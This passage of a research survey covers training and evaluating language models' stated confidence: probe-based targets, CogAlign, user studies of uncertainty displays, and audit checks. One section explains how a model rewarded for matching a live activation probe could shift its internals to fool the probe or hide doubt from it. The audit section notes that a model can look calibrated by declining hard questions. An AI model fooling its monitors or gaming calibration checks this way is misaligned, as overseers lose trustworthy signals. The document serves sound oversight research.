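Xi and colleagues trained a model to state confidence in each sampled answer equal to its agreement, the share of samples that gave the same answer. This target should teach high confidence in repeated errors, but in their data it was also sometimes too low. On 13.4% of trivia questions, agreement was far below the reading of their probe. The model was right 77% of the time on these questions, while agreement averaged only 0.39. If all the right answers to a question had counted as the same answer, agreement would have averaged at least 0.77², or 0.59. The method must therefore have counted some right answers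 as different because their wording differed, the same problem that makes token probability hard to interpret. A better way of grouping answers might improve this target considerably.

### CogAlign and confidence in repeated errors

In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) present CogAlign, a method that trains a model to match a score combining accuracy with agreement. They call this score cognitive confidence and describe it as a measure of the model's internal state. But they calculate it from ten sampled answers and the answer key, without reading the model's activations, so it is not an internal signal in the sense used here.

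They group the wrong answers by meaning and calculate the entropy *E* of the groups, scaled so that it is 0 when all the errors are the same and 1 when ten answers are all different. If the share of right answers *a* is zero, and *u* is the share of refusals, the target is

0.25 × (1 − u) × (1 − E)

If some answers are right, refusals count as errors and the target is

a + 0.25 × (1 − a) × E

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer, G12D, to the sotorasib question all ten times. The entropy is 0 and the target is 0.25. If it gives ten different wrong answers, the target is 0. CogAlign therefore teaches the model to be more confident when it repeats one error than when its errors vary. If the model gives seven right answers and three different wrong ones, the scaled entropy is 0.48 and the target is 0.74, slightly above the model's accuracy.

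The target ranges from the model's accuracy to 0.25 above it, so a model that matched it perfectly would be somewhat overconfident. This makes sense only if the aim is partly faithfulness, so that a model with a firm false belief sounds more confident than one that is guessing. Someone who relies on the answer would want the false belief to sound less confident than the guess, or at least no more confident.

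Another weakness of the reward is that it falls in proportion to the absolute gap between stated confidence and target, which favours the median of the possible targets over their average. Suppose that, among questions a model cannot tell apart, 60% have a target of 1 and 40% a target of 0. At a stated confidence of *q*, the average gap is 0.6(1 − q) + 0.4q, or 0.6 − 0.2q. This is smallest at *q* = 1, so the model gets the most reward by claiming certainty, although it is right only 60% of the time. If the reward used the squared gap instead, the model would do best by stating 60%.

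These flaws did not obviously hurt the test results. On the two question sets used for training, CogAlign reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B from 26.5 to 7.5 and that of Mistral 7B from 27.3 to 7.8, with almost no change in accuracy. AUROC rose from 59.4 to 64.2 in Llama and from 61.0 to 72.7 in Mistral. Training on plain accuracy instead gave an ECE of 10.2 in Llama and 14.8 in Mistral.

Li, He and colleagues also tested Rewarding Doubt, a method from Stangel and colleagues (2025) that rewards stated confidence with a logarithmic score. Its ECE was 9.8 in Llama and 15.3 in Mistral. CogAlign usually had the lower ECE on four unfamiliar question sets, but on sports questions Llama's ECE was 14.0 with CogAlign and 7.5 with Rewarding Doubt.

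CogAlign also separated what a model knows from what it doesn't more clearly than the other methods did. The trained model gave an average confidence of 9.1 out of 10 on questions it always got right and 5.4, still far too high, on questions it always got wrong. The second group contained only questions on which the model's wrong answers varied widely, so the comparison doesn't cover errors the model repeats.

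### Training a model to repeat what a probe reads

The method of Xi and colleagues comes closest to the proposal, because its training target is a reading of the model's activations. They used reasoning versions of Qwen3 14B and Ministral 3 8B. First they trained a linear probe on 10,000 trivia questions to use the activations just before the model wrote an answer to predict whether that answer was right. For Qwen, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 on new trivia questions, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a set of questions about named things that the probe had not trained on, the figures were 0.014 and 0.529.

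They then had the model answer each training question 20 times, read the probe for every answer, and replaced each confidence the model had stated with the probe's estimate. In one example, the model named York instead of Glasgow as the first British city to be a European City of Culture. It gave its confidence as 85% in its reasoning and again at the end. Xi and colleagues changed both numbers to 66% and left the rest of the text the same. Another language model then checked that the wording fitted the new number, to avoid training on phrases such as "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35%. Finally, they fine-tuned the base version of the same model on 10,000 of these edited answers.

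The table gives the main results for Qwen. The unfamiliar sets are EntityQuestions and two others that also contain factual questions.

| Source or target of stated confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets | Brier score, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model, rescaled on trivia | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
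| Share of right answers | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Agreement among answers | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Correctness, using the ConfTuner loss | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe reading for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Average probe reading for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Rescaling the original numbers calibrates the model on trivia but fails on unfamiliar questions. The probe target does much better there, and averaging the probe's readings over all 20 answers to a question improves it further.

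This improvement is informative because averaging discards the probe's information about individual answers. Xi and colleagues found that the probe had little such information. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.948 across all answers but 0.743 when it compared right and wrong answers to the same question, so the trained model has mainly learned which questions it can answer.

The most important comparison for the proposal is with the ConfTuner loss, which uses correctness and no internal signal. The probe-trained models have slightly lower ECE on unfamiliar questions, but the ConfTuner model has higher AUROC and a slightly better Brier score. Xi and colleagues trained the ConfTuner model only once, from a different starting version of Qwen, so small differences in either direction mean little. On this evidence, training on a target read from the activations works about as well as training on correctness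 with a proper scoring rule. Xi and colleagues did not train a model with the reward of Damani and colleagues for comparison.

The probe target did make the stated confidence more consistent within a response. About 22% of responses also stated a confidence level during the reasoning, before the final one. In 28.0% of these, the ConfTuner model's final number differed from the earlier one by more than 20 points, compared with 0.1% for the probe-trained model. The probe-trained model's consistency follows from editing both numbers during training, which could also be done with a target based on correctness.

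### Whether the target has to come from inside the model

One result does seem to favour internal signals. Training on the probe's readings produced a better model than training on the share of right answers among 20 samples, even though that share is a more accurate estimate of the model's accuracy on a training question. To find out why, Xi and colleagues mixed the two targets. ECE on unfamiliar sets was 0.145 when they combined the probe's ranking of the training answers with the values of the sampled accuracies, and 0.233 when they combined the sampled accuracies' ranking with the probe's values. The ranking therefore accounts for most of the probe's advantage.

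The probe's ranking may be easier to learn than the sampled accuracies. A model can answer one obscure question correctly and fail on another that looks just like it. The sampled accuracies record this difference. If it can't be detected in the model's activations, the model can only memorise it question by question, which doesn't help with new questions. The probe's targets leave out whatever the probe can't read from the activations, so they follow patterns the model can learn.

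This explanation is plausible, but it would apply to any predictor that smooths the sampled accuracies into a learnable pattern. A classifier that reads only the question, or a probe on another model's activations, would also leave out the unpredictable part of those accuracies. Ashuach and colleagues found that such outside probes often predict a model's success about as well as probes on its own activations. Training a third student on probe readings from another model would show whether the advantage comes from the model's own state or from smoother labels.

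Another reason to doubt that the trained model is reporting the signal the probe found is that the probe read the activations of the reasoning version of Qwen, while the student started from the base version. A student that started from the reasoning version did slightly worse on unfamiliar questions, with an ECE of 0.135 compared with 0.113. The two versions share most of their knowledge, so the student may well have a similar signal, but its success does not depend on starting from the model the probe examined.

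The student model also learns the probe's errors. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, Xi and colleagues asked each question with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67, and no trained model's was below 0.65. Yax and colleagues likewise found that trained confidence on unfamiliar topics follows consistency more than correctness. On a set of mathematics problems, the trivia-trained probe still ranked answers usefully, but its percentages were no longer calibrated.

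A second study by Cacioli, *Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026), trained eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to state their confidence, using targets from linear probes. Before training, the models stated average confidences of about 95 to 99%, while probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88 in all but one model. In models of up to 32 billion parameters, training brought the AUROC of stated confidence to between 91% and 115% of the probe's. A figure above 100% means the trained model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the probe did, so the model was not simply copying the probe.

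At 70 billion parameters, the best result closed 66% of the gap and came from reading the probabilities the model gave to the different confidence tokens instead of the number it wrote. Developers can use this score, but it does not help someone who sees only the text. The study's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042 also comes from rescaling the scores afterwards. These results concern discrimination more than calibration.

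To test whether training had repaired a connection, Cacioli transferred activations between prompts at the position where the model states its confidence. This changed the stated confidence in the expected direction about 90% of the time and left 83% of the answers unchanged. Transfers at a position in the middle of the question had no more effect than chance. Cacioli interprets this as support for a routing problem, another name for readout failure. The result fits that view, but activations at the position where a model produces a number would strongly affect that number under almost any explanation.

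If training does build such a connection, it may not require a probe. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* describes a model trained only on labels for whether to answer a question or delegate it. Its numerical confidence reports also improved, and the activations behind them came to contain more information about how uncertain its direct answers were. Training on simple decisions seems to have connected an internal signal to the output without anyone specifying the signal. The same could happen in models trained with a scoring rule, which would explain why they come so close to the probe-trained ones.

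### When training changes what the probe reads

A probe's readings can be used in two ways to train a model's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues ran their probe once, on answers that the original model had already written, and used the readings as fixed labels, so the student could match them only by changing what it said. A developer might instead keep the probe attached during training and reward the model whenever its stated confidence agrees with the current reading. This is much riskier because the model could reach agreement by changing either its words or its activations.

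Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% and the probe's estimate is 40%. The probe's estimate is a logistic function of *w·h + b*, which is −0.41 for an estimate of 40% and 2.20 for 90%. Training can therefore make the two match exactly by shifting the activations a distance of 2.6 / ‖w‖ along *w*. This shift need not add any knowledge or make the answer more likely to be right, and the probe would no longer measure what it did before.

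Rewarding a model for low doubt on the probe would be worse, because the easiest way to earn the reward might be to stop representing doubt in the direction the probe measures. Stopping gradients from flowing through the probe would not fully prevent this, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behaviour earns more reward, including ways of writing that happen to produce activations with low doubt scores. An answer key is harder to exploit, because changing the activations cannot make G12D the right answer.

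One way to protect the probe is to train only the layers after the one it reads, so that its input for a given text stays the same. Li and colleagues also changed only later layers when they corrected ratings while the model ran, because changing earlier ones would have altered the probe's input and could have made its score unreliable. This protection is weaker in training than in their method, because a model with retrained later layers will write different text, which produces different activations even in the fixed layers.

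Fixed labels remove the incentive to fool the probe, but the old probe may still fail on the new model because activations can shift for other reasons. Xi and colleagues sampled their training answers at a higher temperature than usual, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Because this changes the activations, they selected the probe again, and the best one for Ministral was at layer 24 instead of layer 20. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves and could easily have a larger effect.

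If the old probe fails after training, the information may have disappeared or only moved. Fitting a new probe to the trained model, using newly graded answers, can help distinguish these cases. If the new probe works as well as the old one did before training, the information is still there in a form a linear probe can read. Agreement between the old probe and the model's stated confidence would be much weaker evidence, particularly if training had rewarded that agreement.

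Training can also make an internal signal easier to find. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability*, the directions associated with confidence reports came to align with those for certainty about the answer, and intervening on the activations changed the reports while mostly preserving accuracy. The model was trained on labels for its decisions, and this training did not reward it for changing how a probe would read its activations. The result is encouraging for training on fixed labels, but it doesn't show what happens when a probe determines the reward.

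## Showing uncertainty to users and auditors

Even a perfectly calibrated "70%" is transparent only if a person can notice it in a long answer, understand it and find out where it came from. Disclosure alone is not enough, because almost no one could use a model's raw activations, even if a product displayed all of them.

The table compares the main ways of showing uncertainty.

| Form | What the reader learns | What stays hidden | Who can use it |
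|---|---|---|---|
| A number, such as "70%" | How likely the answer is to be right, if the number is calibrated | Which part is doubtful, and why | Anyone who can weigh it against the cost of a mistake |
| A hedging word, such as "probably" | Roughly how sure the model claims to be | The probability behind the word | Anyone who reads or hears the answer |
| Declining to answer | That confidence fell below some cut-off | The answer, the cut-off and how close it was | Someone with another source to turn to |
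| Marked passages in a long answer | Where to look first | Errors the detector missed | A reader with time to check some claims but not all |
| A gauge fed by a probe | An estimate that is separate from the model's wording | Whether the probe works on this kind of question | Any user who sees it, though building or inspecting it requires the activations |

### One clinical answer in three versions

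Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed people a chatbot's answer about the oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct version gives a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect one gives 500 mg. Both end by telling the reader to consult a healthcare professional, so that advice doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Suppose a clinician asks a model how to start a particular patient on labetalol. In this invented case, the model could reply in three ways:

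- "Start at 100 mg twice a day."
- "Start at 100 mg twice a day. I am 70% confident."
- "The usual starting dose is 100 mg twice a day. You have not said whether the patient has asthma, and labetalol can narrow the airways."

The bare assertion gives the clinician no reason to treat this answer differently from any other, so the clinician can only adopt a general policy, such as checking everything the model writes about drugs.

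The 70% helps the clinician decide whether to check this answer. Let *p* be the chance that it is right, *C* the cost of checking and *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer. If a check always catches an error, it is worthwhile when

(1 − p)L > C, or p < 1 − C/L

If a wrong dose is 50 times as bad as the trouble of looking it up, the clinician should check any answer with less than 98% confidence. For advice on watering a house plant, a mistake might be only twice as bad as the trouble of checking. The threshold would then be 50%, so the user could act on an answer with 70% confidence.

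But the percentage does not show what to check. The model may be uncertain between 100 mg and 500 mg, which the drug's label would settle, or it may lack a fact about the patient that no drug label contains.

The clinician can act on the reply that mentions asthma by asking whether the patient has it and considering another drug if so. However, this reply gives no probability for the dose itself, and it would mislead if the model were actually unsure about the dose and asthma only sounded like the reason. Naming the missing fact therefore requires more than a measure of how uncertain the model is. Even the categories that Braun and colleagues read from the activations would at best indicate that something is missing, without identifying it as asthma.

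### How people read numbers and words

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young American chatbot users, who all wanted to know how confident a chatbot was but disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

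In a later experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or labetalol. Some answers had no indicator of reliability. Others had source icons, a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of only about a sixth of a standard deviation. The experiment attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so it shows that people notice such indicators but doesn't show whether accurate ones would help them. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer clearly affected their trust.

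Hedging words avoid false precision, but people disagree about what they mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. On average, a person's estimate for a phrase was about nine percentage points away from the group's average. Two people choosing from a scale in five-point steps would pick the same value only about 18% of the time. Seven of the ten language models tested matched the group's average better than a typical person did.

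The models' readings also depended on whether the statement was true. On average, six of the better models attributed a probability to the speaker that was seven points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger gap than people showed. This could distort uncertainty when one model summarises another's answer. In 2024, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that each described a finding as "probable". One headline said scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, while the other called a link between vaccines and autism only "possible". Although "possible" is closer to the truth about vaccines, both headlines misreport how sure the scientists in the passages were.

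Many chatbot answers don't express confidence in either numbers or words, so the reader has to judge from the explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people do this. In one experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. That confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60.

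People also tended to overestimate the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. The questions may have exaggerated this, because Steyvers and colleagues chose them to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 55% right. Someone used to more accurate models would guess too high.

In another experiment, 179 people saw explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, in three lengths. They were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer, and also when it was longer, even though longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where it did. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging for training or steering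 models to hedge, but it is a simulation from selected responses, and participants did not use a model that consistently hedged this way.

### Better estimates without better decisions

On multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Matching the model's wording to its confidence did not make their choices more accurate.

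The task gave them little opportunity to use the warning. A non-expert who learns that the model is unsure about a physics question still has to choose an answer, and the model's may be more likely to be right than a guess. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes similar earlier research, in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust without improving their decisions. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the scores were similar. Stated confidence is most useful to someone with other options, such as the clinician in the labetalol example, who can check a reference book, ask a colleague or wait.

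### Declining to answer

A model that replies "I don't know" has in effect applied a confidence threshold for the user. The threshold should be much higher for a question about a drug dose than for one about a house plant, so a single threshold will withhold too many harmless answers or let through too many dangerous ones. If the model instead gives its answer with a percentage confidence, the user, who knows the stakes, can decide whether that is high enough.

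DeBonis reports in *Can AI Say "I Don't Know"?*, an article about medical uses of AI, that language models do not admit uncertainty by default, though interventions can improve this. When confidence separates right from wrong answers poorly, abstaining more often also withholds many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example where the confidence signal is well calibrated, yet reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers. If 75 of 100 answers were right, a user would receive at most 37 of those and about two wrong ones.

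In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off with a probe. Their system stopped an answer and replaced it with an abstention when the probe's score for any token crossed a threshold. Without this intervention, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The intervention raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for users who expect a helpful system.

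### Marking passages in a long answer

If a long answer contains many correct claims and one false one, a single confidence score for the whole answer cannot show which claim is false. Marking the doubtful parts may help, but readers do not necessarily use the marks to check more carefully.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw one bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or red shading behind individual words. Everyone could follow links or search the web before deciding.

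| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Shading increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, by similar amounts for right and wrong answers. The diagram did not change agreement, but people followed links on only 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any uncertainty display. Their web searches fell from 34% to 25%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without looking for outside evidence. If so, a display can reduce checking even when it adds information about the model's uncertainty.

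These results don't isolate the effect of showing more detail. The shading used token probabilities, which can be low just because several words would fit, while the bar and the diagram used the model's self-reported scores. The visual designs also differed. The researchers did not select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates, so better estimates might have improved decisions where these did not.

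Readers may benefit more from uncertainty marks that come with advice on what to do. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that ranks the doubtful parts of an answer, explains why each deserves attention and suggests a next step, such as a web search or a follow-up question. It is unrelated to Braun and colleagues' readout of the same name. Eighteen people used the interface to check an answer before passing it to a teammate, with a limited number of checks. They worked more efficiently and reported less workload than when each sentence only had a label for low, medium or high support.

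Both interfaces used the same method to estimate whether individual claims had support, so much of the benefit probably came from the presentation. But the full interface also checked for contradictions between claims, and the study was too small and combined too many features to show which ones helped. All participants were aged 18 to 26.

### Catching errors as the text appears

Obeso and colleagues' probe can mark doubtful names, dates and citations while a model is writing. They had Claude 4 Sonnet identify the entities in thousands of long answers and, using web search, label each as supported or unsupported. They trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the model's activations at each token. A second version also adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, which improves detection but can change what the model writes.

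For Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on medical prompts it had not been trained on, and the version with added weights reached 0.91. With false alarms on 10% of genuine entities, the two probes catch 65% and 71% of fabricated ones, respectively, while semantic entropy catches 26%.

The less often a model makes things up, the less likely a highlighted entity is to be fabricated. Suppose an answer contains 50 entities, 10 of them fabricated. The better detector would highlight about seven of the fabricated entities and four genuine ones. If only two were fabricated, it would highlight one or two of those and about five genuine ones. Most highlights would be false alarms, even though the detector's AUROC and false-alarm rate hadn't changed. As models become more accurate, users may learn to ignore the highlights unless developers raise the threshold, which would make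 the detector miss more errors.

The measured error rates are also uncertain because the labels contain mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling process found 80.6% of them but marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as unsupported. Many real errors also come from combining real things incorrectly. For example, labetalol is a real drug and 500 mg is a real dose, but 500 mg is the wrong starting dose of labetalol. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that a detector aimed at individual entities can miss such errors.

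A hallucination detector that waits for more evidence can avoid false alarms, but its warnings come later. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out that if a warning comes ten tokens after a false claim begins, the reader has already seen the claim. For written text, a simple compromise would be to hold back each sentence until the detector has processed all of it.

### Who can read the activations

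Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model and record its activations, but normally only the developer can do this with a closed model. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) acknowledges that its detector does not apply directly to models available only through a developer's interface. Some interfaces provide a few token probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, obtained those of the five most likely tokens from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. But these probabilities come from the end of the network, so they do not allow an outsider to test a probe or intervene in the middle layers.

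Users and most outside auditors of closed models therefore depend on the model's words or on whatever readout the developer provides. A displayed 70% looks the same whether it comes from a probe, from asking the model to rate itself, or from average accuracy on similar questions. To trace it, an auditor would need to know how the developer produced it, which questions they calibrated it on, and whether they had recalibrated it since last changing the model. Braun and colleagues warn that single scores risk "replacing blind trust in the model with blind trust in the uncertainty metric". They offer a map showing where in the reasoning each of four kinds of doubt appears. The map also requires activations, so users of a closed model would see it only if the developer chose to display it.

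Outsiders can't probe a closed model's activations, but they can partly get around this by passing its text through an open model and probing that model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this method on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts with labels for content that the source material doesn't support. Two of the models that wrote the texts were closed. The probe's AUROC was 0.859 averaged over types of task and 0.894 with all texts pooled. The pooled figure is higher partly because some models and tasks produce more unsupported content than others. The paper does not compare the method with a probe on the writing model's own activations, and it makes no claim about medical text.

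Obeso and colleagues also found that their detectors transferred well between models, usually losing 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Detectors based on larger models performed better, and text from larger models was harder to check. The researchers suggest that a small model may not know enough to recognise some of the true claims a larger one makes.

This kind of detector can help an outsider decide whether a claim is likely to be true. But it provides no evidence about whether the closed model represented its own uncertainty or expressed it faithfully, because it doesn't read the model's activations.

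### A separate gauge or a model that speaks for itself

A separate confidence gauge can present confidence in the same way however eloquent or long the explanation is. The developer can recalibrate it without changing the model. It can also be useful when nobody knows how to correct the answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected errors that steering failed to fix. But users of a closed model get a probe-based gauge only if the developer supplies one, and a single percentage does little to help them find the problem.

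When a model describes its uncertainty in words, it can identify a missing fact and answer follow-up questions. But readers may be convinced by the description even when it doesn't match the model's internal signal of uncertainty. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the claims, and a plausible explanation of doubt could have the same effect.

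The clinician would benefit from both the gauge, which helps them decide whether to check the answer, and the explanation, which suggests what to check. They can also use the gauge as a rough test of the explanation. Suppose the gauge shows 70% and the explanation attributes the doubt to missing information about whether the patient has asthma. The clinician can add that the patient does not have asthma and ask again. If the gauge rises to 95%, the explanation gains some support, although adding any text could also have changed the reading. If it stays at 70%, the doubt may well concern something else, such as the dose, and the clinician should look that up before prescribing.

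## Checking a claim that the outputs have become calibrated and transparent

If a developer claims that a model now states calibrated confidence and is transparent about its uncertainty, an outsider with an answer key can test the calibration claim by comparing stated confidence with accuracy. Testing transparency usually requires access to the model's activations, because transparency depends on how stated confidence relates to the model's internal state. The table lists the checks in a sensible order, since an early failure can make later results hard to interpret.

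| Check | What the evaluator does | Result that would refute this part of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on unseen questions | Compares stated confidence with accuracy on questions that played no part in training or in choosing the prompt | The gap is well above what chance would produce in a calibrated model |
| Discrimination | Measures whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, including among answers to the same question | AUROC is near 0.5, or no higher than before if the developer claims the model recognises its errors better |
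| Transfer to new topics | Repeats both measurements on topics and question formats absent from training | The calibration error is about as large as before training |
| Accuracy and answer rate | Counts right, wrong and declined answers before and after | The model gives fewer right answers or declines more questions |
| Faithfulness | Changes the internal signal and the social setting separately | Stated confidence ignores the signal, or shifts under pressure while the signal stays the same |
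| Simple baselines | Compares the model with a constant, renamed confidence levels, response length and a classifier that reads only the question | A baseline does as well |

Counting declined questions matters because a model can look better calibrated by avoiding hard ones. Suppose it used to answer 100 questions and get 60 right, but now declines 30 and gets 55 of the other 70 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 79%, which nearly matches a stated confidence of 80%, but the user gets five fewer right answers. A loss of ability can also improve calibration, as it did in the model that Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier penalty alone.

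### Fixing the measurement in advance

Confidence scores depend on how researchers collect them, so the evaluator should settle the procedure before seeing any results. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how much the procedure affects comparisons between stated confidence and token probability. The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, making 20 combinations. Each model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. Kim and Kang kept the guess, its stated probability and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the guess when calculating its token probability.

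In one version, this text was just the question followed by "Answer:". In another, it was the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| | After the bare question | After the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |
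| ECE of token probability | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.433 |

Stated confidence separates right from wrong answers better than token probability does after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt, even though the answers are the same. The average ECE of token probability hardly changes, but only because large changes in individual combinations cancel out. Within a combination, the ECE gap between the two signals moved by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the gap's average size of 0.304 after the bare question. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the signal with the lower ECE clearly changed. Differences in procedure could therefore explain some of the disagreement in earlier research about which signal is more reliable.

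Most of the shift came from adding an instruction to give only a short guess. This removed the advantage of stated confidence, even though the prompt with this instruction does not ask for confidence either. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply barely affected the AUROC comparison. Others therefore can't repeat the measurement if a paper reports only whether its prompt asked for confidence.

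The result also depends on which answer string is scored. Researchers sometimes score the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, so token probability and stated confidence apply to different answers. When the answer followed the original prompt, this substitution lowered the average token probability by 0.458.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is written, which can matter more than whether the answer is right. On trivia questions, Kim and Kang gave the models two accepted forms of the same right answer, and the models gave the standard form 0.114 more confidence than the alternative. Over all the question sets, they gave a right answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model.

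By comparison, using a different formula for ECE changed the gap by at most 0.027. The rule for marking answers had a large effect only when the prompt was the bare question. There, requiring an exact match with the reference answer changed the ECE gap by 0.181.

Kim and Kang conclude that no context is neutral and sensibly advise researchers to read token probability in the context where they will use it. If a model will use the score to decide whether to give its own answer, the relevant context is the prompt that produced the answer. The results mainly concern short free-text answers without prior reasoning. The shift also appeared in four larger models of up to 72 billion parameters, but it was weaker in base models. With multiple-choice questions, the signal with the higher AUROC never changed.

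### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

A confidence estimate can do well on both ECE and AUROC without taking any account of the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, demonstrate this with a simulation. Each question has its own probability *p* of a right answer, with *p* spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the estimator reports *p* whatever the answer is. Its ECE is almost zero and its AUROC is 0.83. The AUROC follows from a short calculation. High values of *p* are more common among right answers, where the density is 2*p*, than among wrong ones, where it is 2(1 − *p*). The chance that a random right answer has a higher *p* than a random wrong one is

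∫₀¹ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6

If a model answered G12C on one run and G12D on the next, this estimator would give both answers the same confidence.

Xia and colleagues therefore propose three further measures. Robustness is whether confidence stays the same when someone rewords the instruction. Stability is whether it stays the same for answers with the same meaning, and sensitivity is whether it changes when the meaning changes. They tested 10 ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. On a set of science questions, stated confidence scored 0.99 for robustness and 1.00 for stability but only 0.03 for sensitivity. A probe applied to the end of the answer scored 0.21 for sensitivity and 0.89 for robustness.

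High robustness alone means little, because a model that outputs 95% confidence for every answer is perfectly robust. The rewordings were also mild, such as replacing "answer the question" with "provide an answer to the question". Ghosh and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the response format, and stated confidence was not robust to those changes.

Sensitivity has the opposite weakness because it counts any change in confidence, even a rise for a worse answer. In the simulation, an estimator that reported 0 or 1 at random had a sensitivity of 0.18, not far below the probe's 0.21 on real questions. The evaluator should therefore also calculate AUROC among answers to the same question. This can be much lower than the overall AUROC, as it was for Xi and colleagues' probe.

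### Calibrated but unfaithful, and faithful but miscalibrated

Two hypothetical models show why good calibration cannot establish transparency. Model A answers 200 questions about drugs. It has learned to state 90% confidence when the drug is well known and 60% when the drug is obscure. It also has an internal signal between 0 and 1, but this signal does not affect its stated confidence.

| Model A's questions | Internal signal | Stated confidence | Right answers |
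|---|---|---|---|
| 100 about well-known drugs | 0.9 | 90% | 90 |
| 50 about obscure drugs | 0.9 | 60% | 45 |
| 50 about obscure drugs | 0.3 | 60% | 15 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence and 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence. But it states the same 60% for obscure drugs whether or not it knows them. Its stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.70, while the unused signal would reach 0.80. Its calibration also depends on fame continuing to predict accuracy. If a new drug becomes famous after the model's training data ends, the model may state 90% and be wrong.

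Model B's statements are faithful because they match its internal signal exactly, but they are 20 points overconfident because the signal is too high. Of the 100 answers with a stated confidence of 90%, 70 are right, and of another 100 with a stated confidence of 60%, 40 are right.

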